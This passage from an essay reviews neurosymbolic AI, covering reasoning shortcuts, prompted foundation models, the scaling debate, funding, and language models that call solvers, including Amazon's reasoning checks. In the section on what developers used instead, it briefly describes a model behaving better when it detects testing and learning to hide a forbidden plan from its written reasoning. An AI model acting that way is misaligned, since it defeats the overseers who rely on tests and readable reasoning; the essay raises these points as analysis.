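Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The system satisfies its rules and gets the right answers, but its symbols don't mean what people intended. This is a form of the specification gap. A proof that the ambulance stops whenever the fact "pedestrian" is true would be valid, but it wouldn't protect pedestrians if the system used "pedestrian" to mean something else.

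Manhaeve and colleagues had found an extreme case in their own system. They gave it three pictures and told it only that the first two digits add up to the third. The network soon learned to call every picture a 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. The original task does not have this problem because each pair is labelled with its actual sum, and a pair labelled 8 cannot consist of two 0s.

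They solved it by adding a term to the loss that rewards the network for using a variety of digits across each batch of pictures. With a weight of 2 on this term, the network still labeled every picture a 0. At 4 it sometimes learned the correct digits, and at 8 it always did. The fix works because people know that the pictures show many different digits, but it does not help when a wrong reading is as varied as the right one.

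Another of their experiments had this harder form. Each image showed two coins, and the label gave only whether they lay with the same side up. Two networks had to learn to read one coin each. Four solutions fit the labels equally well, because the networks can swap coins and can also swap the meanings of "heads" and "tails". The team ran the training 100 times for each number of extra images in which they labelled one coin as heads or tails:

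| Extra labelled images | Intended meaning | Another meaning that fits | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without labels, a quarter of the successful runs found the intended solution, as expected with four equally good choices. With ten labels, the runs found it almost every time.

So a few direct labels can fix the meaning of a symbol, at least when there are only two symbols and the images are simple. But neurosymbolic researchers had promoted these systems partly because they did not need such labels. Someone also has to know which symbols need labels, and accuracy on the final task does not show which ones do. Readable symbols do make shortcuts easier to find, but only if somebody compares the symbols with the images and notices, for example, that a pedestrian has been labelled as a red light.

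### From trained pipelines to prompted models

The most successful tests of this approach went beyond digits to questions about pictures. CLEVR contains computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in different colours, sizes and materials. In a typical question, a system must say what a cylinder is made of, where the cylinder is identified by how its size compares with that of a yellow metal cube. This requires recognising the objects and then following several steps of reasoning.

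In 2019 Jiayuan Mao and colleagues presented the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which translates each question into a short program and runs it on the objects a neural network finds in an image. The system learned from questions and answers, without labels for the objects' colours or shapes. It answered about 99% of the questions correctly, and did almost as well with a tenth of the training images. The best end-to-end networks of the time matched it when trained on all the images but fell far behind with a tenth. Its advantage was that it needed fewer training images, and that advantage would shrink if a model could learn about objects from another source.

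Foundation models do exactly this. They are large models trained on general data from the internet, and they can take on a new task from written instructions, called a prompt, and perhaps a few examples. In 2025 a group at the University of Pennsylvania argued that they should take over the work of specially trained networks. The group includes Mayur Naik, who had helped to develop two leading systems of the older kind, Scallop and ISED. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, kept the hand-written program but had a prompted foundation model supply its facts. They compared this with Scallop and ISED, whose networks they trained for each task:

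| Task | Best trained system | Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 72 billion parameters | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 7.5% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Family relationships in a story | 40.0% | 56.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| CLEVR | 75.0% | 25.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82.3% | 21.5% | 39.0% | 50.9% |

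Training still beat prompting on three of the five tasks. But the larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one on all of them, and every prompted model dates from early 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

To see why the trained systems won, Stein and colleagues also examined the questions that Scallop answered correctly but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the same program, got wrong. Scallop's network had extracted the right facts in only 14% of these cases on CLEVR, and in none on the family stories. In one story, Benjamin is Timothy's uncle, and the question is how he is related to Timothy's granddaughter Connie. Gemini read the story correctly, but the program could not derive an answer from the facts. Scallop's network misread Benjamin as Timothy's son, which makes him Connie's uncle, the answer the dataset counts as correct.

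On the leaf task, the program identifies plants by the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. Ten people looked at leaves on which the two systems disagreed, and most of their answers contradicted Scallop's on edge and shape, although Scallop had named the right plant. They rarely agreed with one another on texture, which suggests that the photographs do not show it clearly. In these cases, Scallop's lead came from shortcuts. But the figures cover only questions that Gemini got wrong, so they do not show how often Scallop misreads its inputs overall.

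A prompted model avoids one cause of shortcuts. It isn't trained against the program, so training can't distort its meaning of "son" or "smooth" to produce the right final answer. It also relies less on the peculiarities of one dataset. On handwritten arithmetic, adding a little noise to the images lowered the trained system's score by 21 percentage points and the prompted system's by 6. A prompted model can still misread an image. On CLEVR, Gemini identified a metal cylinder as rubber, but the researchers could trace the error because the program works from named facts.

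The program remained useful. Gemini was less accurate when it answered CLEVR or family questions by itself, writing out its reasoning step by step, than when it supplied facts to a program. On the family questions, the gap widened as the number of reasoning steps grew. A large end-to-end model could therefore replace the trained network more easily than the rule.

The comparison is weak on CLEVR. Stein and colleagues count a win for prompting there because Qwen reached 90% and Scallop 75%, although the concept learner had reached about 99% six years earlier. The set-ups differed, but a well-designed trained system might have kept its lead. Model size is also a drawback of prompting. The Qwen model has 72 billion parameters, more than a million times as many as the 44,000 in DeepProbLog's digit network.

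Stein, Naik and colleagues conclude in another version of *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (2025) that prompting with a program "can replace task-specific" neurosymbolic training. In the first version, they allow for exceptions. For specialised fields missing from internet data, they would train a foundation model further on the few examples available. Where computing power is limited, they see a use for small models derived from large ones. Marra and colleagues add that logical knowledge could reduce the resources needed to train such small models, though this is still a hypothesis.

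People wrote the program for each of the five tasks and chose which facts the program needed. Stein and colleagues regard this as the main remaining problem, since nobody can write a program in advance for every question a user might ask. One response is to have the language model write the program too.

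## The argument over scaling, and where money and researchers went

Prompted foundation models could replace some specially trained networks because companies had trained the models at enormous scale. Two works from 2019 and 2020 argued for training at this scale, one from the history of AI and the other from measurements.

### The case for scaling

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His main reason was that computation keeps getting cheaper. When researchers have a fixed amount of computation, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But they soon have far more computation, and methods that can use it overtake theirs.

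His examples came from games, speech and vision. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs that used search and learning from self-play had similar success at Go. In the 1970s, statistical methods for recognising speech beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later did better with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

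Sutton accepted that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but he thought that the gains level off and that the knowledge can then make a system too complicated to benefit from more computation. A team could in principle work on both built-in knowledge and methods that use more computation, but he wrote that "time spent on one is time not spent on the other".

Sutton's essay counts against some neurosymbolic methods more than others. He objects to building in human knowledge, not to using symbols, and the chess program's search through possible moves was itself symbolic. The PID controllers in the racing sketch are the kind of knowledge he wanted to leave out, but a solver that proves properties of a network is a general search method that benefits from faster computers. Even the successful vision networks have some built-in structure. Sutton mentions convolution, which applies the same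 detector at every position in an image.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much language models improve as they grow. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from the web and recorded the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With enough data and training, the loss followed a power law:

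L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into lists of numbers. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters and about 1.60 for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. Since e^−2.30 ≈ 0.10 and e^−1.60 ≈ 0.20, a model 117 times as large would typically give the right token a probability of 20% instead of 10%.

Under this formula, doubling the number of parameters always multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A company could therefore estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying to train it. But because the exponent is small, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. A similar formula for computation has an exponent of 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

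Kaplan and colleagues also worked out that a developer with ten times the computation should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

They found that, within wide limits, the shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This suggested that size mattered more than clever design, although the team did not test designs that included logical rules or programs. Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach a given loss, whereas neurosymbolic researchers had expected from learning theory that they would need more. That theory describes the worst case, so the measurements do not contradict it, but it turned out to be a poor guide to large language models.

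The models also improved on books and encyclopedia articles roughly in step with their improvement on web text. Kaplan and colleagues had found a form of generalisation that came from scale instead of structure. But all of these texts were ordinary human writing, so the result is little evidence of how the models would handle truly unfamiliar situations.

A scaling law is a curve fitted to past measurements, and nobody has derived it from a theory of how networks learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope differs between experiments, and its formula for the loss includes a constant that scaling cannot remove. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the 2020 formulas of Kaplan and colleagues with a later revision by DeepMind. It finds that the relationship between loss and computation, as Kaplan and colleagues measured computation, is not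 an exact power law, though a power law fits well over a limited range. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that the improvement must eventually flatten out. The loss also measures only how well a model predicts text, so a model that predicts internet text well will also predict the falsehoods in it.

### The case against relying on scale

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training data, and in 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Belle and Marcus list six weaknesses of purely neural systems: they reason poorly over several steps, need a great deal of data, cannot easily take in expert knowledge, do not explain their answers, may produce outputs that break a rule, and fail when conditions change.

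A valid inference stays valid when its terms change. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for. Belle and Marcus suggest, however, that language models do well on problems from their training data but make mistakes on slight variations. They cite 2025 studies from Apple and Salesforce in which models failed to carry out procedures precisely, and conclude that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable".

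Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) added arguments about cost and data in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*. They cited an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, more than researchers outside large companies can afford. Training GPT-3 took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly 400 times what a human brain uses in its first 18 years. They also feared that the world might not contain enough data for models to keep improving. They doubted that scaling alone would produce rigorous reasoning, because models with near-perfect scores on one set of logic problems had failed on another set of the same kind.

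Their alternative was to supply knowledge that a model would otherwise have to learn. One system for predicting how an off-road vehicle moves has laws of physics built in, and it matched the best earlier system with 1% of the training data and about 3% of the parameters. In another study, people judged texts that had to satisfy logical constraints. A 7-billion-parameter language model, joined to a smaller model that tracked the constraints, did over 30% better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In both cases, as with adding handwritten digits, people could state the relevant knowledge exactly, so neither result shows what to do when they cannot.

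Velasquez and colleagues also offered AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft, as a counterexample to Sutton. AlphaStar began by learning from 987,000 recorded games between skilled players, and a version without this human data did much worse. Velasquez and colleagues conceded that more training might have closed the gap. The example is also weaker support for symbolic methods than it looks, because AlphaStar learned human strategies from data rather than from hand-written rules.

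### A puzzle test for both kinds of system

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, an ability at the centre of this dispute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The system must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, but all the rules use ideas almost everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness.

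Nicky Case and Nora Danger wrote a program called AlexNot to see how far symbolic methods could get without any neural network. AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, looks for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and people can read every program it finds. It repeatedly modifies a set of candidate programs, favouring those that are simple and make few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors guide its choice of modifications.

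AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time for each, at a cost of $0.000035. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the results in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The two scores are not directly comparable, because anyone can study the public puzzles in advance, whereas ARC Prize tests commercial models on puzzles it does not publish. AlexNot also costs far less to run than a language model. At $10 per million tokens, its budget for a puzzle would buy three or four tokens from a language model, too few to write down the answer.

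Still, the choice of puzzles alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 80 points. Symbolic search can solve some of these puzzles with very little computation, but a large neural model can solve nearly all the ones it was tested on. AlexNot's pattern detectors are built-in knowledge of the kind Sutton advised against, and its low score fits his view. But AlexNot used so little computation that the comparison cannot show where its method would stop improving.

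Case and Danger do not want AI to return to purely symbolic methods. AlexNot combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they take as evidence that the two approaches work better together. They also used Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, to help with the code and research.

### Which predictions held up

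The critics' forecasts about ability have held up poorly. Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, wrote that performance "seems to plateau on benchmarks". Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 paper introducing ARC-AGI-2 reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3, and the best score rose by more than 90 points over the next eighteen months. The benchmark's puzzles usually combine two or more hidden rules, so this gain is also evidence against Belle and Marcus's view that language models were probably unreliable for complex reasoning.

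The data shortage that Velasquez and colleagues feared did not prevent this rise. The rise does not confirm the 2020 formulas, which describe how well a model predicts text rather than how well it solves puzzles. Kaplan and colleagues also made a broader forecast that larger language models would perform better. That forecast fits results such as those of the two Qwen models, where the larger model did better on every task.

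The critics have a partial defence. Velasquez and colleagues had already noted that models were improving by using more computation when answering, which differs from scaling in the original sense. Some systems also use symbolic tools such as proof checkers, which Belle and Marcus count as neurosymbolic. But these points concern how models improved, and the critics had also expected less improvement.

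Their forecasts about cost and control have been more accurate. After the CNRS workshop in 2026, Marra and colleagues wrote that academics would mostly find it difficult to compete with companies for the next "killer app", because companies have much more data and computation. Large models still lack guarantees, since training can encourage a model to follow a rule but cannot enforce it.

The success of scaling did not refute the four safety arguments. Sutton, and Kaplan and colleagues, made claims about performance and did not argue that a larger model would be easier to trust. But scaling increased how much performance people give up when they use a safer but weaker system. In 2018, a team that chose a readable program over a neural network had somewhat slower laps in a racing simulator. A company that restricted itself to such programs now would be unable to offer most of what its customers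 pay for.

### Papers, money and people

The number of papers on neurosymbolic AI grew in the early 2020s, even if the approach lost ground. Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, counted 53 papers in 2020 and 236 in 2023. The totals depend heavily on the search method. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) also reports a rise but found only 55 papers for 2023. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found only a few dozen papers from the previous decade at the leading AI conferences.

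None of these counts measures a share of all AI research, which also grew quickly. A more than fourfold rise in three years probably outpaced the field, so the share may well have risen, but from a very low level. Even 236 papers are a tiny part of a field that publishes tens of thousands a year.

Trust was also a minority interest within neurosymbolic research, with only 28% of the papers that Colelough and Regli reviewed dealing with explainability and trustworthiness. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* rated only a few of the systems it surveyed medium or above for explainability. The field could therefore grow without doing much to strengthen the safety arguments.

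Neurosymbolic AI still had support among researchers. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a November 2025 Nature article, describes a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The vast majority thought that neural networks alone would not match human intelligence, and most expected symbolic AI to play a large part. Two prominent researchers disagreed. Sutton said that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake", and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

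The community has its own conference and journal, but it is small. In July 2025, 34 researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss how to combine deep learning with large databases of facts. Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues call it a "nascent community" in their report, *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, 35 years after Towell and colleagues compiled rules into a neural network. The participants still disagreed about what counts as neurosymbolic, including whether large language models do.

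Public spending followed a similar pattern. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded two programmes related to the safety arguments. DARPA (2017) announced the first, Assured Autonomy, which aimed to make vehicles with learned components more predictable. In *Assured Autonomy*, the programme's manager, Neema (2017), quoted a RAND Corporation estimate that conventional testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page describes an alternative to relying on testing alone, called "continual assurance", in which engineers establish safety provisionally at the design stage and the system keeps checking it in use.

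DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first results, which came after 18 months. A small aircraft taxiing on an airfield detected and avoided an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured its camera. A military ground vehicle followed a planned path around obstacles, using a learned component that sorted laser readings into "ground" and "not ground". The team had proved some mathematical properties of that component. An undersea vehicle inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map of the area. Neema said the methods still needed important work before real-world use, such as covering more hazards and coping with changes in the environment.

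In 2022, DARPA invited proposals for a second programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Velasquez managed the programme, and *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced its teams. The *ANSR* page gives two reasons for going beyond earlier methods. First, when engineers find a fault in a neural network, they can only retrain the network, which may not remove the fault. Second, a safety component that takes over whenever the network behaves oddly may do so too often for a vehicle to finish its mission. Shields have the same weakness. ANSR was meant to build symbolic knowledge into the learning itself, so that a safety component would need to take over less often.

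Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) gives ANSR's budget as $9.6 million in 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. It attributes the final drop to a reorganisation and probably to the programme nearing its end. The total of about $47 million is a quarter of the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra. In mid-2025 the Pentagon also awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, for prototypes rather than basic research. The maximum value of each contract is more than four times ANSR's total budget.

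ANSR was also a small part of DARPA's spending, which GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* puts at nearly $5 billion. But the agency has not abandoned the idea, and in 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA, a new programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. Public funding continued, but private spending on large models was far larger.

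The movement of researchers is harder to measure. Some, including Chaudhuri, went to industrial laboratories, while others moved to universities or stayed in them. By 2025 Velasquez and Neema held university posts, and Jiayuan Mao, who had led the work on the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, was due to join the University of Pennsylvania. These few careers are not enough to establish a trend. Changes of method are better documented. Naik, for example, moved from training networks inside logic programs to prompting foundation models.

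Neurosymbolic AI most clearly lost influence over how developers build and check the leading models. GPT-3 had no built-in domain-specific language, and its training used no logical rules. Symbolic tools have since become central to the leading models, as Marra and colleagues say, but these tools mostly work alongside a large neural network whose workings people still cannot read and have not proved correct.

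### What developers used instead

Developers of large models could not read a network with hundreds of billions of parameters as a program or prove much about it, and most of what they wanted from it was too vague for a shield to enforce. They came to base their trust mainly on testing, training on human preferences, interpretability research and reading the model's written reasoning. To make models generalise, they relied on scale and very broad training data rather than on structure.

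Testing replaced proof. Developers give a model thousands of tasks, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and count the failures. This works for a model of any size and needs no formal specification, since people or other models can judge the answers. But it gives little information about rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each task, it passes n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is about 5% when p ≈ 3/n. A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure may still fail about three times in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

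Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption fails if the model can detect it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

**Training on human preferences** took the place of written rules. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer x a score r(x) such that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

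1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, for example, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

This gets around the problem that stopped verifiers, because people can recognise a helpful answer without being able to define helpfulness. But it leaves another specification gap, because the scores reflect what people approved of when comparing answers, and people may approve of a confident mistake that they fail to notice. Marra and colleagues also point out that the method changes a model's behaviour without ensuring that anything inside the model has the intended meaning. Garcez objects that correcting a model's failures case by case is too costly and exposes data labellers to some of the worst material on the internet.

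Interpretability researchers try to recover some of the readability that programs offered. They look for parts of a trained network that respond to something recognisable, such as the attention heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated words, and change those parts to see whether the output changes. These experiments can show that a part matters for the inputs tested, but they cannot rule out that another part does the same job or that the network contains something dangerous. The engineer who read the racing program could see its whole policy, while an interpretability researcher usually sees only a small fraction of a network's policy.

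**Reading the reasoning** is easier because many current models write intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps and may notice a plan that nobody had thought to forbid, which is also what made readable programs attractive. But a network may reach its answer in a different way from the one it writes down, whereas a program's text determines what the program does. Researchers can test for this by altering or deleting steps. If the answer stays the same, those steps may not have mattered.

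The model also produces its reasoning, so training can change it like any other output. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, it may learn to keep the plan without mentioning it.

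## Language models that call programs and solvers

A language model can write a program instead of reasoning in words, and an ordinary computer then runs the program to get the answer, so the written steps do determine the result. Since about 2022, developers have connected language models to outside software of this kind, which they call tools. The model writes a new program for each question, whereas people still wrote the programs in Stein and colleagues' tests.

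### From a question to a program and back

Suppose someone asks how many bottles a warehouse holds if it has 1,417 crates of 38 bottles each.

1. The developer's instructions list the tools the model can use and the format for requesting them.
2. The model reads the question and writes a request, here the line of Python `1417 * 38`.
3. Software outside the model recognises the request and passes the code to an interpreter, a program that carries out code step by step.
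4. The interpreter returns 53,846, and the software adds this number to the text in front of the model.
5. The model writes its answer or makes another request.

For a question about rules, the model can instead write logical formulas and send them to a solver. *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the language model only translates the problem and a sound solver finds the answer. A sound solver never derives a conclusion that doesn't follow from the formulas.

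Three early systems set the pattern. Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models in 2022. With this method, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 72% of a set of school maths problems by writing Python, compared with 66% when it reasoned in words. ReAct, from Princeton and Google in the same year, alternates written reasoning with actions such as a web search, and the model reads each result before choosing its next action. In a simulated household described in text, ReAct completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the same model without written reasoning. Logic-LM (2023) translated logic puzzles into formulas for a solver and returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could correct them. On average it scored 18% higher than the same models reasoning in words.

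Tools do not remove every source of error. Chiatti and colleagues point out that reliability also depends on which tool the model picks and how it combines the results, both of which they call "often brittle". An early mistake can spoil every later step.

### Where the guarantee ends

Imagine a staff handbook that says parental leave is open to staff with "more than 12 months" of service. If m is the number of months, the correct rule is

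eligible ↔ m > 12.

A language model translates the sentence but writes "at least 12" instead:

eligible ↔ m ≥ 12.

Ana has worked for exactly 12 months and asks whether she can take leave. To prove that she can, the solver checks whether three statements can all be true: m = 12, the translated rule, and "Ana is not eligible". They cannot, because the translated rule makes her eligible at m = 12. The solver therefore certifies that Ana is eligible, although she is not eligible under the handbook.

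The solver made no mistake. Its certificate guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas correctly translate the handbook. This is the same specification gap as before, but now a model writes a new specification for each question, and often nobody checks it.

The error is also easy to miss, because both versions of the rule give the same answer for someone with 8 or 30 months of service. If the company tests the system on 60 imaginary employees, one for each length of service from 1 to 60 months, only one test reveals the error.

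In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call it "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness" when a translation runs and gives the expected verdict but differs in meaning from a reference translation. They prove that no check based on the verdict alone can distinguish such a translation from a faithful one.

A solver can find the fault if it has a trusted formula to compare against. Two formulas A and B are equivalent if neither "A and not B" nor "B and not A" can be true. Here the solver would search for a number of months that is at least 12 but not more than 12, and it would return 12. However, a company that already has a correct formula doesn't need the model's translation.

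A model can also go wrong by giving the solver the conclusion as a fact. If it enters "Ana is eligible", the solver will return that answer whether or not the rules support it. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by rejecting any proposed fact that the rules are supposed to derive. The model may state how long Ana has worked, but her eligibility must be derived from the rule. This doesn't help if the model misreads her length of service or the rule itself.

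### How often translations go wrong

Singh and colleagues collected 950 language-model translations of 197 problems. Every translation gave the same solver verdict as the reference translation, but 260 of them, or 27%, were not equivalent to it. This rate comes from a benchmark, not ordinary use, and excludes translations that failed to run. A translation can also differ from the reference and still be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous text.

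The same team also had models translate problems for a solver and counted the correct final answers. Claude Opus 4.7, no longer Anthropic's strongest model, got 96% of a set of school maths problems right but only 68% of StepGame, which requires working out how objects lie relative to one another from a series of statements. A smaller model, GLM-4.7-flash, got 76% and 23%. The solver's deduction was exact in every case, so most of the difference between the models must come from their translations.

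Solvers still help a great deal with questions that take several steps. Li and colleagues tested models on legal questions that required combining two to four rules, on formal mathematics and on medical calculations. Having a program carry out the derivation raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points over reasoning in words or looking up relevant passages. A single translation, with no further checks, gave most of the gain.

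### Checking a translation without an answer key

**Voting.** A system can translate the same text several times and accept an answer only if most translations agree. Li and colleagues derived a limit on how often a system that votes over k translations gives a wrong answer:

error ≤ β + e^(−2kδ²).

Here β is the share of questions on which the model tends to repeat the same mistake. On all other questions, each translation independently gives the right answer with a probability of at least ½ + δ. If δ = 0.3, the second term falls from 0.41 with five translations to 0.03 with twenty, but β stays the same however many translations the system makes. For example, if a model usually translates "more than" as "at least", its wrong translations will outvote the occasional correct one.

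Li and colleagues also had a model compare the extracted facts with the original contract. For one DeepSeek model, this removed a quarter of the wrong answers that remained after a vote between two translations, but the system also answered fewer questions. The checking model can misread the text in the same way as the translating model.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and used a solver to compare the two formulas. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. According to a separate language model, the English translation had drifted from the original rule 1.4 to 2.5 times as often where the formulas disagreed as where they agreed.

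Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two formulas still doesn't prove them correct. The faulty leave rule would be translated back into English as "at least 12 months of service" and then into m ≥ 12 again, so the formulas would match even though both were wrong.

**A trained checker.** Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a formula matches a text, using a solver and reference formulas to label the training examples. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, the checker scored the faithful one higher 96% of the time. A method based on translating the formula back into text did so 58% of the time, on a smaller set of examples. The checker did much worse, at 64%, on one unfamiliar style of logic problem. It is also a neural network, so the certificate now depends on a component that nobody has proved correct.

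### Amazon's reasoning checks

Developers who use language models to judge cases against a written policy usually just include the policy in the prompt, according to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026). Amazon Web Services sells an alternative called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a policy, such as an airline's refund rules, and the service checks the company's chatbot's answers against a version of the policy written in logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon, describes how the service works.

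The service first turns the policy into logic:

1. It splits the document into sections.
2. A language model finds the statements in each section that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. If the formulas contain errors such as bad syntax, the model tries again.
3. The service combines the sections and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
4. People can then review the result. They can read the rules in a fixed style of English, test them with questions, and look at warnings about contradictions. This step is optional.

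One document of 274 pages produced 1,467 rules.

To check a chatbot's answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P, such as "the visitor is a senior", and a conclusion C, such as "the visitor cannot enter". By default, all three translations must agree. A solver then checks them against the policy rules M. If M and P together imply C, the answer is valid. If they imply the opposite of C, it is invalid. If they imply neither, the service returns one situation in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.

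The paper's main example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 fee to process the discount. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 and are worth $1 each, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. The park also adds a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot says this is not enough.

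The chatbot is wrong because the visit costs less with credits. Without credits, it costs (0.6 × $37.50 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75. If the visitor uses credits, the fee before tax is 0.75 × $37.50 + $10 = $38.125. Credits that cost $9 cover $15 of it, and the visitor pays the other $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125 before tax and about $35.34 after. The solver found this option, while two Claude models available in 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

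The example also shows that the answer depends on the translation. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", and Amazon's version applies it to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the full fee of $38.125 instead, the route with credits costs $35.94, so the cheapest visit is $35.75 and the chatbot was right.

Amazon claims a "soundness" of over 99%. An and colleagues define this as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, using policies that nobody had reviewed. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 should have been approvals:

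| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 13.6% |
| LINC, another system that uses a solver | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

About one in 18 of the service's approvals was wrong, which is the figure someone needs when they see an approval. Its soundness of 99.4% counts ten wrong approvals against all 1,689 decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. The service also approved only 15% of the answers it should have approved. A single language model acting as judge approved almost four times as many correct answers, and its approvals were only slightly less reliable.

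An and colleagues consider the low approval rate acceptable because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. Their service also reports which rules support a verdict, so people can check it. Realistic policies are hard to translate. Among the older systems, Logic-LM failed to produce a usable translation in 1,149 of the 1,689 cases, and LINC failed in 696.

Human review seems to help. After the team spent several hours correcting the logical version of Ryanair's refund policy, correct approvals on 62 test cases rose from 11 to 20 and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But only 18 of the cases called for a rejection, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The team had also used some of the test cases while making corrections.

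Some faults came from the policy itself. It offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim, and no solver can settle that. In another case, one rule refused refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers who had been denied boarding. The model failed to treat the second rule as an exception to the first, so the service flagged a contradiction.

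There appears to be no published independent test of the service. Amazon's test set is not public, and its researchers made most of the wrong answers in it by mechanically editing correct ones, for example by removing a condition. They acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

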